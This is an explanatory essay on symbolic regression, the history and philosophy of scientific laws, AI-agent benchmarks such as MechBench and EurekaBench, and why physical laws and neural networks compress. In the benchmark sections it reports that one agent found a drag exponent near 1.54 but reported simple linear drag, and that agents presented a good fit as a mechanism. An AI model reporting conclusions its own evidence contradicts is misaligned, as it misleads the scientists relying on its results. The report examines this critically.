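Including every operator that might be useful makes the search larger. Doubling the number of operators that take two inputs, from four to eight, multiplies the number of five-operator trees by 32, from 31 million to a billion. Functions like sine add even more. A five-operator tree has 11 nodes, so if the program can apply sine or not at each one, each tree has 2¹¹, or 2,048, versions.

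An unneeded operator can also make a wrong formula shorter than the right one. Suppose a spring's pull is 2x − 0.4x³, where x is how far it is stretched, and the measurements cover x between −0.52 and 0.52. The formula 1.8094·sin(1.1056x) differs from the true pull by at most 0.00013 over this range, and it has six nodes while the cubic has nine.

If each reading has a typical error of 0.002 and each node costs 3 bits, the cubic would need about 36,000 readings to have the shorter description. With fewer, the program should return a sine, even though the spring has nothing to do with angles or waves. At x = 3, the sine gives a pull of −0.3, while the true pull is −4.8.

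The tanh formula for Kepler's law depended on the allowed operators. A program without tanh could have found another wrong curve, but not one that levels off in quite the same way.

### Can one universal operator avoid the choice?

In principle, E avoids both problems, since it can express every calculator function and the search has no other operators to misuse. This is partly why Odrzywołek proposes it for symbolic regression. He trains a fixed tree in which each input to E begins as a mixture of 1, x and the output of the node below. Gradient descent adjusts the mixtures, and the program then rounds each one to just one of its terms.

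Training found the correct formula in every run for trees two levels deep, but in only about 25% of runs at three or four levels and under 1% at five. At six levels, all 448 attempts failed, and multiplying two variables requires a tree with eight. Trees of five or six levels did recover the correct formula when training began near it, so the difficulty is getting close enough in the first place.

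*EML Trees Are Universal Approximators* (2026) proves that trees of a generalised version of E can approximate a broad class of functions as closely as you like. The proof doesn't show that training will find those trees.

Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, tested the effect of changing the operator by training three-level trees with E and then replacing it with sinh(x) − arctan(y). They rebuilt the target formulas from the new operator so that the correct tree kept the same shape. For one network design, recovery of one shape fell from 100% to 0%, while recovery of a target the network had failed to find under E rose to 100%. With arctan(x) − sinh(y), the same design recovered none of the targets.

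This nearly isolates the effect of the library, although the target functions changed too. The correct formula was always available and the same size, so neither a missing operator nor a longer formula explains the failures. Gupta and LaGrow attribute them to E greatly amplifying changes to its first input and often damping changes to its second, which makes training adjust some parts of the tree much more strongly than others. Trees that split into two equal branches failed in all 3,776 attempts, whichever operator they used.

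### Restricting the library

In practice, most researchers use an ordinary library and restrict how a program can combine its operators.

**Requiring consistent units** rules out formulas such as a length plus a time, or the sine of a length. The sine formula for the spring would fail this test if its constants were pure numbers. It passes if constants can have units, because 1.1056 per metre times a length in metres is a pure number. Banning constants with units would also reject T = a^1.5, since a distance to the power 1.5 isn't a time. Kepler's law would then pass only if the inputs included the Sun's mass and the gravitational constant.

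**Nesting limits** forbid combinations such as a sine inside a sine. They would have excluded exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), the implausible formula for cosmic inflation, but they can also exclude real laws. For example, the Gompertz curve, a standard description of tumour growth, has one exponential inside another. In HarnessSR, described by Li and colleagues, a language-model planner sets these limits separately for each problem, and it can exclude a correct law just as a person can.

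A system can count some operators as more than one node when it measures a formula's size. The genetic programming system Brush, for example, gives each operator its own complexity, and Aldeia's thesis lists the values. If sine counted as four nodes, the sine formula for the spring would have size 9, the same as the cubic. The pendulum's correct formula would grow from size 4 to 7 and still be smaller than the cubic alternative.

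**Learned priors** derive these penalties from existing equations. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira estimate each operator's probability from the operators around it. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 sines and only two have another sine directly inside. A nested sine would then add a penalty of log₂(500), or about 9 bits, instead of the usual 3 or so. This discourages unusual combinations without banning them, but it also favors formulas that resemble those scientists have already written.

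**Learned concepts** can change during the search. LaSR (Grayeli et al., 2024) uses a language model to describe what the best formulas so far have in common, such as a power-law relationship. It stores these descriptions and uses them to suggest new formulas. A person still chooses the basic operators, but the system learns how to combine them. KeplerAgent (Yang et al., 2026) first looks for physical properties such as symmetries, then uses them to configure the search program.

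### Has the person already made part of the discovery?

Tan and colleagues write that PySR assumes nothing about a formula's form beyond the chosen operators and a size limit. A critic could reply that choosing the operators is already part of the discovery. Someone who adds sine to the allowed operators for the pendulum probably knows that the input is an angle.

Suppose a person picks 8 operators from a list of 20, and formulas can also use four symbols for variables and constants. There are 125,970 ways to pick the operators, so the choice supplies at most 17 bits of information. It also cuts the number of symbols from 24 to 12, which saves one bit per node, so a 15-node formula takes 54 bits instead of 69. The person's contribution is substantial, but the program still has to find most of the formula. Stating the choice takes 17 bits and saves 15, so selecting a library for a single formula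 doesn't shorten the total description.

The objection that the operators supply the answer is stronger when someone adds a special operator after seeing the data, because they can put as much of the answer into its definition as they like. For example, the operator K(a) = a^1.5 contains all of Kepler's third law. A library fixed in advance and used on hundreds of problems contains much less of the answer to any one of them.

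The choice of variables can help the search as much as the choice of operators. For example, the formula for redshift drift was much easier to find when the data included the expansion rate.

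## When does a compact formula explain anything?

Kepler published T = a^1.5 in 1619, and nobody knew why it held until Newton derived it in the 1680s. Johann Balmer's formula for the colours of light from hydrogen went unexplained for 28 years. The Titius–Bode rule correctly predicted the distance of an undiscovered planet but later failed. All three began as short formulas that fitted the data for no known reason, which is also what a symbolic regression program returns.

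### Three formulas and what became of them

Kepler's astronomy was very accurate for its time. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes how one change to the Earth's orbit helped him cut the error in Mars's predicted position from over 4 degrees to less than a sixtieth of a degree. Newton then showed where the third law comes from. For a circular orbit the argument is short. Keeping a planet of mass m on a circle of radius a with period T takes an inward force of 4π²ma/T². Gravity supplies GMm/a², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Setting the two equal gives

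T² = (4π²/GM)·a³

The planet's mass cancels, so one formula works for every planet. Newton's theory also shows that Kepler's law is slightly wrong. The planet pulls on the Sun too, so M should be M + m. Kepler's law gives Jupiter an orbital period of 11.868 years. Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, so the correction shortens the period to 11.862 years, the measured value.

Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, started in 1885 with the wavelengths of four visible lines in hydrogen's spectrum. He found that

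λ = 364.56·m²/(m² − 4) nanometres

gives all four, for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6, to within about one part in 40,000. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a more general formula, which for hydrogen is

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

where n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers and R is a constant. Balmer's lines have n₁ = 2. Setting n₁ = 3 gives lines in the infrared, which Friedrich Paschen observed in 1908. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913. In his model, an atom's electron can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n², and light carries away the difference between two of them. He calculated R from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, and came within about 6% of the measured value. The constants were too uncertain at the time for a closer test.

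The Titius–Bode rule dates from 1766. It gives the planets' distances from the Sun as

a = 0.4 + 0.3·2^k

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury needs an exception (drop the second term), and in 1766 there was nothing at k = 3.

| | Rule | Actual distance | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.387 | 3% |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3% |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0% |
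| Mars | 1.6 | 1.524 | 5% |
| Ceres (discovered 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.203 | 0% |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.537 | 5% |
| Uranus (discovered 1781) | 19.6 | 19.19 | 2% |
| Neptune (discovered 1846) | 38.8 | 30.07 | 29% |

The Titius-Bode rule puts Neptune 8.7 astronomical units too far from the Sun. Kepler's law still works for Neptune, giving a period of 164.9 years when the actual period is 164.8.

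### Could anyone have told them apart beforehand?

By 1801 the Titius–Bode rule had just passed two tests on new objects, so held-out data wouldn't have exposed it. The first test was Uranus. The distances of neighbouring planets known in 1766 differed by factors of between 1.4 and 3.4. If the next planet's distance could have exceeded Saturn's by any factor in that range, with equal probability on a logarithmic scale, it would have landed as close to the rule as Uranus did about one time in 20. The match was therefore decent evidence for the rule, though it turned out to be misleading.

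The rule's inaccuracy was a better warning. Astronomers already knew the planets' relative distances to well under 1%, so measurement error could not explain the 5% misses for Mars and Saturn, and the rule could be a rough pattern at best. Balmer's formula, by contrast, matched his four lines about as closely as anyone could measure them.

The rule was also flexible, with three constants, an exception and an empty slot to fit only six planets. Hayes and Tremaine (1998), in *Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws*, generated random planetary systems and rejected those with planets too close together to be stable. Rules of this type fitted the random systems about as well as they fitted ours. Our system fitted better only when Hayes and Tremaine allowed the traditional exceptions, which people had chosen to suit our system.

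The most useful test was to try each formula on another system. Jupiter has four large moons, and astronomers knew their distances and periods well before 1766. Callisto is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io is, and the ratio of their periods is 4.46^1.5, or 9.4. So Kepler's law holds for the moons, with a different constant. The Titius–Bode rule doesn't fit them. Its gaps between neighbours are equal once (0.3 and 0.3) and then keep doubling, while the gaps between the moons are 249, 399 and 812 thousand kilometres. If the rule was only ever about the Sun's planets, it is a summary of one short table.

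Someone with a formula from PySR can run all of these checks. They help separate laws from coincidences, but Rydberg's formula passed them for years before anyone knew why it worked.

### What counts as an explanation?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as a deduction of the thing to be explained from at least one law of nature and, usually, some particular facts. For example, Kepler's third law and Mars's distance from the Sun together imply Mars's orbital period. On this account, a fitted formula explains individual cases if it is a law, but the formula itself stays unexplained until someone deduces it from more general laws.

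Deducing a fact from a law isn't enough to explain it, though. A pendulum's length explains its period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, and T = 2π√(L/g) lets you calculate the period from the length. You can rearrange the formula and deduce the length from the period just as validly, but the period doesn't explain why the pendulum is that long. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed another problem themselves. Kepler's laws follow from the statement "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases", but that statement doesn't explain them.

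In *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward (2003) considers what would happen if someone changed part of a pendulum system. Lengthening the string changes the period, but changing the period another way, such as by moving the pendulum to the Moon, doesn't change the string's length. On this view, a formula explains to the extent that it correctly predicts the effects of such changes.

Kepler's law then explains a little, because it correctly predicts that the Earth's year would last 8 years if you moved the Earth to 4 astronomical units. But it doesn't cover a change in the Sun's mass, as Newton's law does. The Titius–Bode rule fails the same test, because moving the Earth would break the rule. Bohr's model predicts what happens if the hydrogen nucleus has twice the charge, which Rydberg's formula for hydrogen can't. The constant R in that formula should be about four times as large, and it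 is for helium with one electron left. When Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016 rather than 4, Bohr recalculated it, allowing for the slight motion of the nucleus, and got 4.00163.

Most symbolic regression uses observational data, so a good fit is weak evidence about what would happen if someone changed a variable. PySR's formula in the 2022 competition used noisy copies of the true terms. It would predict well but be useless for working out the effects of an intervention, because changing a copy does not change the outcome.

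Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, ask for more. The variables in a model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them to causal relations between those parts. One of their main examples is a model of two fingers moving back and forth:

dφ/dt = −a·sin(φ) − 2b·sin(2φ)

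Here φ is how far the two fingers are out of step. People who start by moving their fingers in opposite phase switch to moving them in phase as they speed up, and the equation reproduces this switch when b/a falls below 1/4. Kaplan and Craver accept that the equation predicts well but deny that it explains, because a and b don't correspond to anything in particular in the brain or muscles. SINDy could return an equation like this one.

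Scientists can also find a mechanism for a formula after fitting it to data. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted equations to the currents in a squid's nerve and made the flow of potassium proportional to n⁴, where n depends on the voltage and its history. They warned that the good fit was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Biologists later found that a potassium channel consists of four matching parts. This gave the exponent a plausible physical meaning, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equation explains more now than it did in 1952.

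### Is unification enough?

Michael Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) argued that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without a reason. Newton, for example, replaced separate rules for planets, falling objects and tides with a single theory. Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) counted patterns of argument instead of facts, and preferred the theory that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. By Kitcher's standard, merely joining Boyle's law to Kepler's laws is not an explanation, because it lengthens the list of patterns without adding any conclusions.

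On this view, Rydberg's formula explained something in 1888 because it brought order to the spectra of several elements, whereas Kaplan and Craver would say it explained nothing until Bohr supplied a mechanism. Newton is an awkward case for anyone who insists on a mechanism, because he never said how the Sun pulls on a planet across empty space, yet few people would say he failed to explain the orbits. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) tries to remove the conflict by treating laws as mechanisms with a very broad scope.

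Unification seems to suit symbolic regression, since both aim for short descriptions. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes this connection using description length. A few numbers for each orbit, plus Newton's laws, can replace a thick book of planetary positions, and the same laws make the motions of moons and comets unsurprising.

But a program given only one dataset can't measure how well a formula unifies different phenomena. Newton's version of Kepler's law is T = a^1.5/√M, where M is the central body's mass in solar masses. It has six nodes, while the original has three. For the six planets M is always 1, so both formulas make the same predictions, and any preference for short formulas selects Kepler's. The extra nodes improve the predictions only when the data include other systems, such as Jupiter's moons. Kepler's version gives Io a period of 1.3 hours, while Newton's gives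 the correct 1.77 days. Someone has to decide that planets and moons belong in the same table, and this was a large part of Newton's achievement.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

Researchers have started to test AI systems on more than fit. In SciLaws-Bench, described earlier, a better-fitting formula was only slightly more likely than chance to be more valid. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built simulated worlds in which a familiar law is altered. For example, gravity falls off as r^−2.3 instead of r^−2, and drag grows as speed to the power 1.6 instead of linearly. An agent based on Claude Code gets a table of observations with neutral variable names and reports a law. One test checks the law's predictions for later times and new starting conditions, and another checks whether the law has the right form.

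| | Predicted well | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Altered drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Altered gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Altered spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In one of the drag runs, the agent's own fit gave an exponent of about 1.54. It reported ordinary linear drag anyway because that was simpler, and still passed the prediction test, with errors of 2.3% and 8.4% against a limit of 10%. Drag slows everything down, so trajectories under different laws end up looking alike. (Researchers have found a similar split in a transformer that predicts orbits.)

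Gravity has the opposite problem. A slightly wrong constant puts the planet further out of position with each orbit, which probably explains the failed predictions. The exponent is easier to find because it has a conspicuous effect on the orbit's orientation. Under an inverse-square force, the long axis of an elliptical orbit stays fixed, but with an exponent of 2.3, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns by about 70° each time round. One agent used this turning to reject the inverse-square law.

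Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned runs, and only two of those used unaltered laws, so the results can't show whether familiarity with the textbook law caused the errors. The paper also describes success as recovering the mechanism, but this is closer to exact recovery of a law, because an exponent of 1.6 describes drag but doesn't explain what the air is doing.

### MechBench: the law and what produces it

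MechBench, from the Tsinghua lab behind SRHarness, scores the law and the mechanism separately. According to 机器之心, it has 512 problems, including a core set of 80 for closer analysis. The team started from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered them in scientifically meaningful ways, so that an agent couldn't answer by reciting a textbook. The agent gets observations and some scientific background, and must return a formula for the observations and the hidden mechanism behind it.

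To grade a mechanism, the team uses "mechanism probes", which are questions about internal quantities that the law alone doesn't determine. The team's example is a planet's acceleration toward the Sun. This is a poor illustration, because anyone who assumes a circular orbit can calculate the acceleration from the distance a and period T as 4π²a/T², without knowing about gravity. Asking how the acceleration would change if the Sun were lighter would be a better probe.

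Different mechanisms can produce identical observations. Planetary orbits depend on G and the Sun's mass only through their product, so a heavier Sun with proportionally weaker gravity would produce the same orbits. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, notes that real datasets rarely identify a unique mechanism. To reduce this ambiguity, MechBench's developers searched for rival mechanisms that were equally plausible and fitted equally well, and removed the problems where they found one. This makes the grading fairer, but problems may still have rivals that the search missed. It also makes the problems easier than real science, where the ambiguous cases remain.

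The results for the core set, with both models running in Codex, were:

| | Law recovered | Mechanism recovered | Mechanism wrong when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

The newer model is much better at recovering both laws and mechanisms. The gap between the two grew from 21 to 25 points, but a correct law was also more likely to come with a correct mechanism. Both models did worse as the team made more alterations, especially on mechanisms. With five alterations, GPT-6 Astra recovered 50% of the laws and 12.5% of the mechanisms. Part of the gap between laws and mechanisms may come from the scoring, since a mechanism counts as correct only if every part is right.

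When the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law and asked only for the mechanism, it recovered 45% of the mechanisms on the core set and 49% on the full set. The core set result rose from 11 problems to 36, so not having the law was a large part of the difficulty. 机器之心 stresses that the model still recovered less than half. The 44 core problems it failed even with the law are the better evidence that finding a mechanism is a separate skill.

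### EurekaBench: what can you learn from the answer?

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a scientist could learn from an agent's mechanism. Its 26 problems come from current research in six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and nuclear fusion. An agent has up to four hours to run experiments in a simulator, then submits an explanation, a working program and its experiment log. One score is based on the program's predictions. For the other, two AI judges answer 306 yes-or-no questions about whether particular insights follow from the mechanism. For an Antarctic ice shelf, one such insight is why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched.

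| | Predictive accuracy | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents surpass human scientists on prediction, but in these figures the best agents score slightly lower. The gap in insights is much larger, partly because of how the test works. The questions draw partly on what human scientists had already learned from these problems, and an agent gets no credit for an insight the questions don't cover. The human figures also reflect published research, not four hours' work.

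Other details suggest the agents' scores are too generous. The judges could run further experiments in the simulator to see what followed from a mechanism. Without it, they credited Claude Fable 5.1 with 22.7% of the insights instead of 42.4%. A fusion expert thought the model's work on one problem was better than the other submissions, but closer to a master's student's than a researcher's.

Experts who read the logs found agents treating a good fit as an explanation. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the response matched its target, then presented the result as the mechanism. In a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noted that an effect might be an artefact of the simulation but didn't change the relevant setting to check, although the simulator was available. Changing it would have been the kind of what-if test that Woodward's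 account calls for.

Geng and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems. The insight portion of its overall score rose by 32.5 points on the neuroscience problem and 15.8 on the fusion problem. So the agent could reach many of these insights once it knew what to look for, but a scientist with a puzzling new observation has no such questions to work from.

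## Why do physical systems have compact laws, and do the reasons apply to neural networks?

Symbolic regression can succeed only if a short formula exists. Physics has many such formulas, and in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that nobody could explain why. One of his examples was the law of gravity, which Newton could verify only to within about 4% but which proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. Another was quantum mechanics, where Heisenberg's original rules made no sense for helium, which has two electrons, but the equations developed from them gave its lowest energy to within one part in ten million.

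Wigner also noticed how much these laws leave out. Newton's laws give a planet's acceleration once you know where everything is, but they don't tell you how many planets there are or where they started. Physicists call such facts initial conditions and don't expect a short formula for them. (The Titius–Bode rule was an attempt at one.)

### From 5,151 numbers to one

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, list several properties that make physical laws short. We can see the effect of three of them by counting. Suppose 100 beads sit on a ring, and xᵢ is how far bead i has moved along the ring from its resting place. We want a formula for the energy of the whole arrangement.

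| Assumption added | Coefficients for n beads | For 100 beads |
|---|---|---|
| A polynomial of degree 10 | (n + 10)! / (n!·10!) | 47 trillion |
| Degree 2 only | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 5,151 |
| Only neighbours interact | 3n + 1 | 301 |
| All beads are alike | 4 | 4 |
| Turning the whole ring changes nothing | 2 | 2 |

The 5,151 coefficients are one constant, 100 for the xᵢ, 100 for their squares and 4,950 for the products of two different beads. Locality leaves only the 100 products of neighbours. If the beads are alike, each kind of term needs just one coefficient. (Lin and colleagues give 2n and 3 for these two steps, apparently because they leave out some of the constant and linear terms.) If turning the ring doesn't change the energy, the linear terms have to vanish and the other terms have to combine into

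energy = c + (k/2)·Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²

This is the energy of identical springs with stiffness k. The constant c does not affect the motion, so the single number k describes the ring, whether it has 100 beads or a million.

We can partly explain why physical laws have low order. Near a resting position, almost any smooth energy function looks quadratic, for the same reason that sin(θ) looks like θ for a small swing. Higher-order terms also tend to fade when you observe a system only on large scales. Even the standard model of particle physics has no terms above fourth order. Locality and symmetry also account for short laws, but they are themselves regularities and are harder to explain, so part of Wigner's puzzle remains.

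The fourth property is composition, meaning that complicated things arise through a sequence of simple steps. Lin and colleagues' example is a satellite map of the radiation left over from the early universe. About ten numbers set the pattern of density fluctuations, the fluctuations shape the radiation, and radio noise from our galaxy and the detector is then added. The final dataset has around 10¹² numbers, but a handful of papers and programs describe the steps that produce them.

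Lin and colleagues warn that a simple law usually becomes complicated if you discard some of its variables, as with the uncounted predators, or record mixtures of them.

### Details that stop mattering

Another proposed reason is that most microscopic details have no visible effect on large scales. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied particles hopping along a line, with seven probabilities for moving up to three sites either way. Here are two such rules:

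| | Stay | 1 site (each way) | 2 sites (each way) | 3 sites (each way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Rule B | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0 | 7/32 |

After one step, a particle is still at its starting point 14% of the time under rule A and 50% under rule B. After 100 steps, the figure is 1.99% under both. The two rules have the same average hop (zero) and the same variance (4), and after many steps almost nothing else about the rules affects where the particles are. This is why the diffusion equation describes ink in water without including the shape of a water molecule.

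Machta and colleagues measured the effect with the Fisher information matrix, which records how much the predicted observations change when the parameters change slightly. Each eigenvalue measures sensitivity to one combination of parameters. After the particles take one step, all seven eigenvalues are equal. After several steps, they spread over many orders of magnitude. The largest correspond to the rate at which particles appear, the drift and the diffusion constant. A combination whose eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller takes about 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure. A model of magnetism with 13 parameters behaved similarly. As they sampled the magnet's atoms more sparsely, the observations stayed sensitive to only two combinations, one for temperature and one for the applied field.

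*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that we can understand a complicated world because the predictions of many models depend mostly on a few combinations of their parameters. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that a model whose predictions vary smoothly enough must have a few combinations that matter a lot and many that hardly matter.

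But the simplicity depends on the question. Machta and colleagues stress that neither of their models was simple at the microscopic scale, and that no hierarchy should appear if each experiment measures one parameter at a time. Specifying the seven hopping probabilities takes seven numbers, or six if particles never appear or vanish.

### Do physicists only study what compresses?

Physicists may find compact laws because they study the simple parts of nature, even if nature as a whole isn't especially simple. Wigner raised this worry himself, crediting it to a student who was puzzled by how narrowly scientists choose the data for testing their theories. Galileo's rule that objects fall at the same rate works because he restricted himself to fairly heavy ones, and he would not have found it by studying falling leaves.

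Evolution may have similarly selected which problems we notice and solve. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) proposes that we focus on the problems that mattered to our ancestors, and that local methods are good enough for those. Some other questions about the physical world may not be local.

Selection probably explains much of why textbooks contain so many short laws and so few formulas for crime rates, but it explains Wigner's examples much less well. If you search many phenomena for one that fits a short formula, you will find a good fit to the data you have, but you have no reason to expect the formula to hold 40,000 times more precisely than you could check when you found it, or to work on a new atom. The Titius–Bode rule, which failed for Neptune, is the kind of formula that selection alone should produce.

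### Which of these reasons carry over?

A trained neural network isn't a law of nature, but some of the same reasons could make its computations compressible.

**Symmetry and locality** carry over best in image networks. A layer that turns one million-pixel image into another needs 10¹² weights if every output can depend on every input. If each output depends only on a 3 × 3 patch, the layer needs 9 million. If every patch also uses the same weights, it needs nine. Convolutional networks work this way, and a transformer likewise applies the same weights at every token position. But a model's parameter count already reflects this sharing. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.5 billion weights even after sharing, and no further symmetry makes one of them predictable from another. Attention also lets distant tokens affect each other directly, so locality is of little help.

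Networks do still have a symmetry, since you can reorder the units in a layer without changing what the layer computes. For a layer of 1,000 units, this shortens the layer's description by about 8,500 bits. If each unit has 1,000 inputs, the layer has a million weights, which take up 16 million bits at the usual 16 bits each, so the saving is only about 0.05%.

**Composition** carries over in principle. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n inputs together, which is about a million for 20 inputs. A deep network can multiply them two at a time with four units per multiplication, so 76 units do the work, plus a few to carry values forward. Four are enough because, for any smooth curved function σ and small u and v,

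σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u) ≈ 4σ″(0)·u·v

as long as σ″(0) isn't zero. A researcher who found those four units could replace them with a single ×. However, the proof is about what networks can represent. Lin and colleagues point out that even if the true formula is a low-order polynomial, the weights of a network trained on its data may not reveal it.

**Insensitivity to detail** partly carries over to neural networks. Machta and colleagues found a steep hierarchy of parameter combinations in several models, one of which was a neural network. A few combinations of weights may therefore largely determine the network's overall behaviour, but each combination can involve every weight, so the network can still be hard to interpret. How many combinations matter again depends on what is measured. Measuring average accuracy is like measuring the spread of particles after 100 steps,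 while asking a language model for a million separate facts is closer to measuring every hopping probability.

### The bias toward simple functions

Training might also favour simple computations. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes the network's whole behaviour, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They chose the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

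If every function were equally likely, they would almost never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their 128-bit strings a lot. The results fitted a theoretical limit:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability of function f, K(f) is its complexity, and a and b are constants for the network. The estimated probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude.

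Simple functions are also rare, which works against this bias. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found that the two effects nearly cancel. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

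The earlier work had no good way to change the strength of the bias, so some other property of the networks could have been responsible for their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh as the activation function and starting with larger random weights. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. When the true function was simple, networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the test half. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns with images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

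This is good evidence that small networks favour simple functions before training starts, and that the preference survives training. It is less clear how far this extends to large language models, where Mingard and colleagues expect training to add other biases. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers favoured simplicity more than an older kind of language network did. The preference isn't always useful. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work that used it to construct noisy datasets on which transformers fail. The preference isn't inevitable either, since *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that it depends on design choices, especially the activation function.

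A simple function can still have a complicated implementation. Valle Pérez and colleagues' network has about 2,000 weights, yet 128 bits are always enough to write down what it does, because it gives a one-bit answer to each of only 128 possible inputs. A language model has too many possible prompts for anyone to list its answers to all of them. A preference for simplicity can also at best select the simplest function that fits the data, and if the data contain a billion unrelated facts, that function is still enormous.

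### How much can a network store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information transformers can store by training them on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The number of bits in such a dataset is known exactly. The amount a model has stored is that number minus the bits still needed to encode the dataset with the model's help. As the datasets grew, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight hold no information about the data.

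At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Suppose someone fills it with random data. There are 2^(28.8 billion) possible contents, and to preserve everything, each needs its own description. There are too few short descriptions to cover them all, so nearly all the descriptions must be about 3.6 gigabytes long, whatever interpretability method produces them.

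The exact figure is uncertain. Morris and colleagues estimated capacity from models with up to 6.9 million parameters, so applying their estimates to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of more than 1,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels with a different family of transformers and reports 0.78 bits per parameter as an amount achieved, not a maximum. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would still hold nearly 0.8 gigabytes, equivalent to several hundred long novels of random characters.

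The more serious weakness is that real language models aren't trained on random data. Morris and colleagues mention a real 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times its estimated capacity, so it can't store the text word for word. They found that once a model reaches capacity, it memorises less about individual examples and relies more on general patterns. The 3.6 gigabytes is therefore an estimate of how much a model could hold, and we don't know how much of a real model's contents would compress further.

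Morris and colleagues separate what a model knows about particular training examples from what it knows about the source of the data. Some of this second, more general kind of knowledge surely can't be reduced to a compact law. For example, a famous person's year of birth appears in many documents, so it probably counts as general knowledge, even though no rule predicts it from other facts.

### A short procedure and a long table

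Suppose a model stores the birth years of a million people, all born within the last 200 years. If the years are unrelated, each takes 7.6 bits, so the list takes about 1 megabyte, or 2 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. No formula can shorten that list much. But the procedure for deciding which of two people is older is very short, since it only looks up both years and compares them. A researcher who found this procedure would not need to list the years to explain how the model decides who is older.

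Physicists also separate laws from the particular facts they apply to. Kepler's law has three nodes, and the planets' distances are in a separate table that the law doesn't shorten. Wigner had already set initial conditions aside when he marvelled at how compact the laws of nature are. By this standard, it's unfair to demand that an account of a language model also compress all the knowledge stored in the model.

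The division works only if the network keeps its procedures separate from its facts, and training doesn't require that. The same weights could do some of both. There could also be so many unrelated procedures that a list of them would be another long table. English has thousands of idioms and exceptions, and a network might handle each with its own small mechanism.

### Can anyone explain a whole network?

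Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting to find compact explanations of neural networks. They regard these networks as complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. In their view, it may be impossible to reduce a terabyte of weights to an explanation that a person could hold in mind. They recommend starting with patterns across many units that correspond to concepts or behaviour, as meteorologists study storms rather than molecules.

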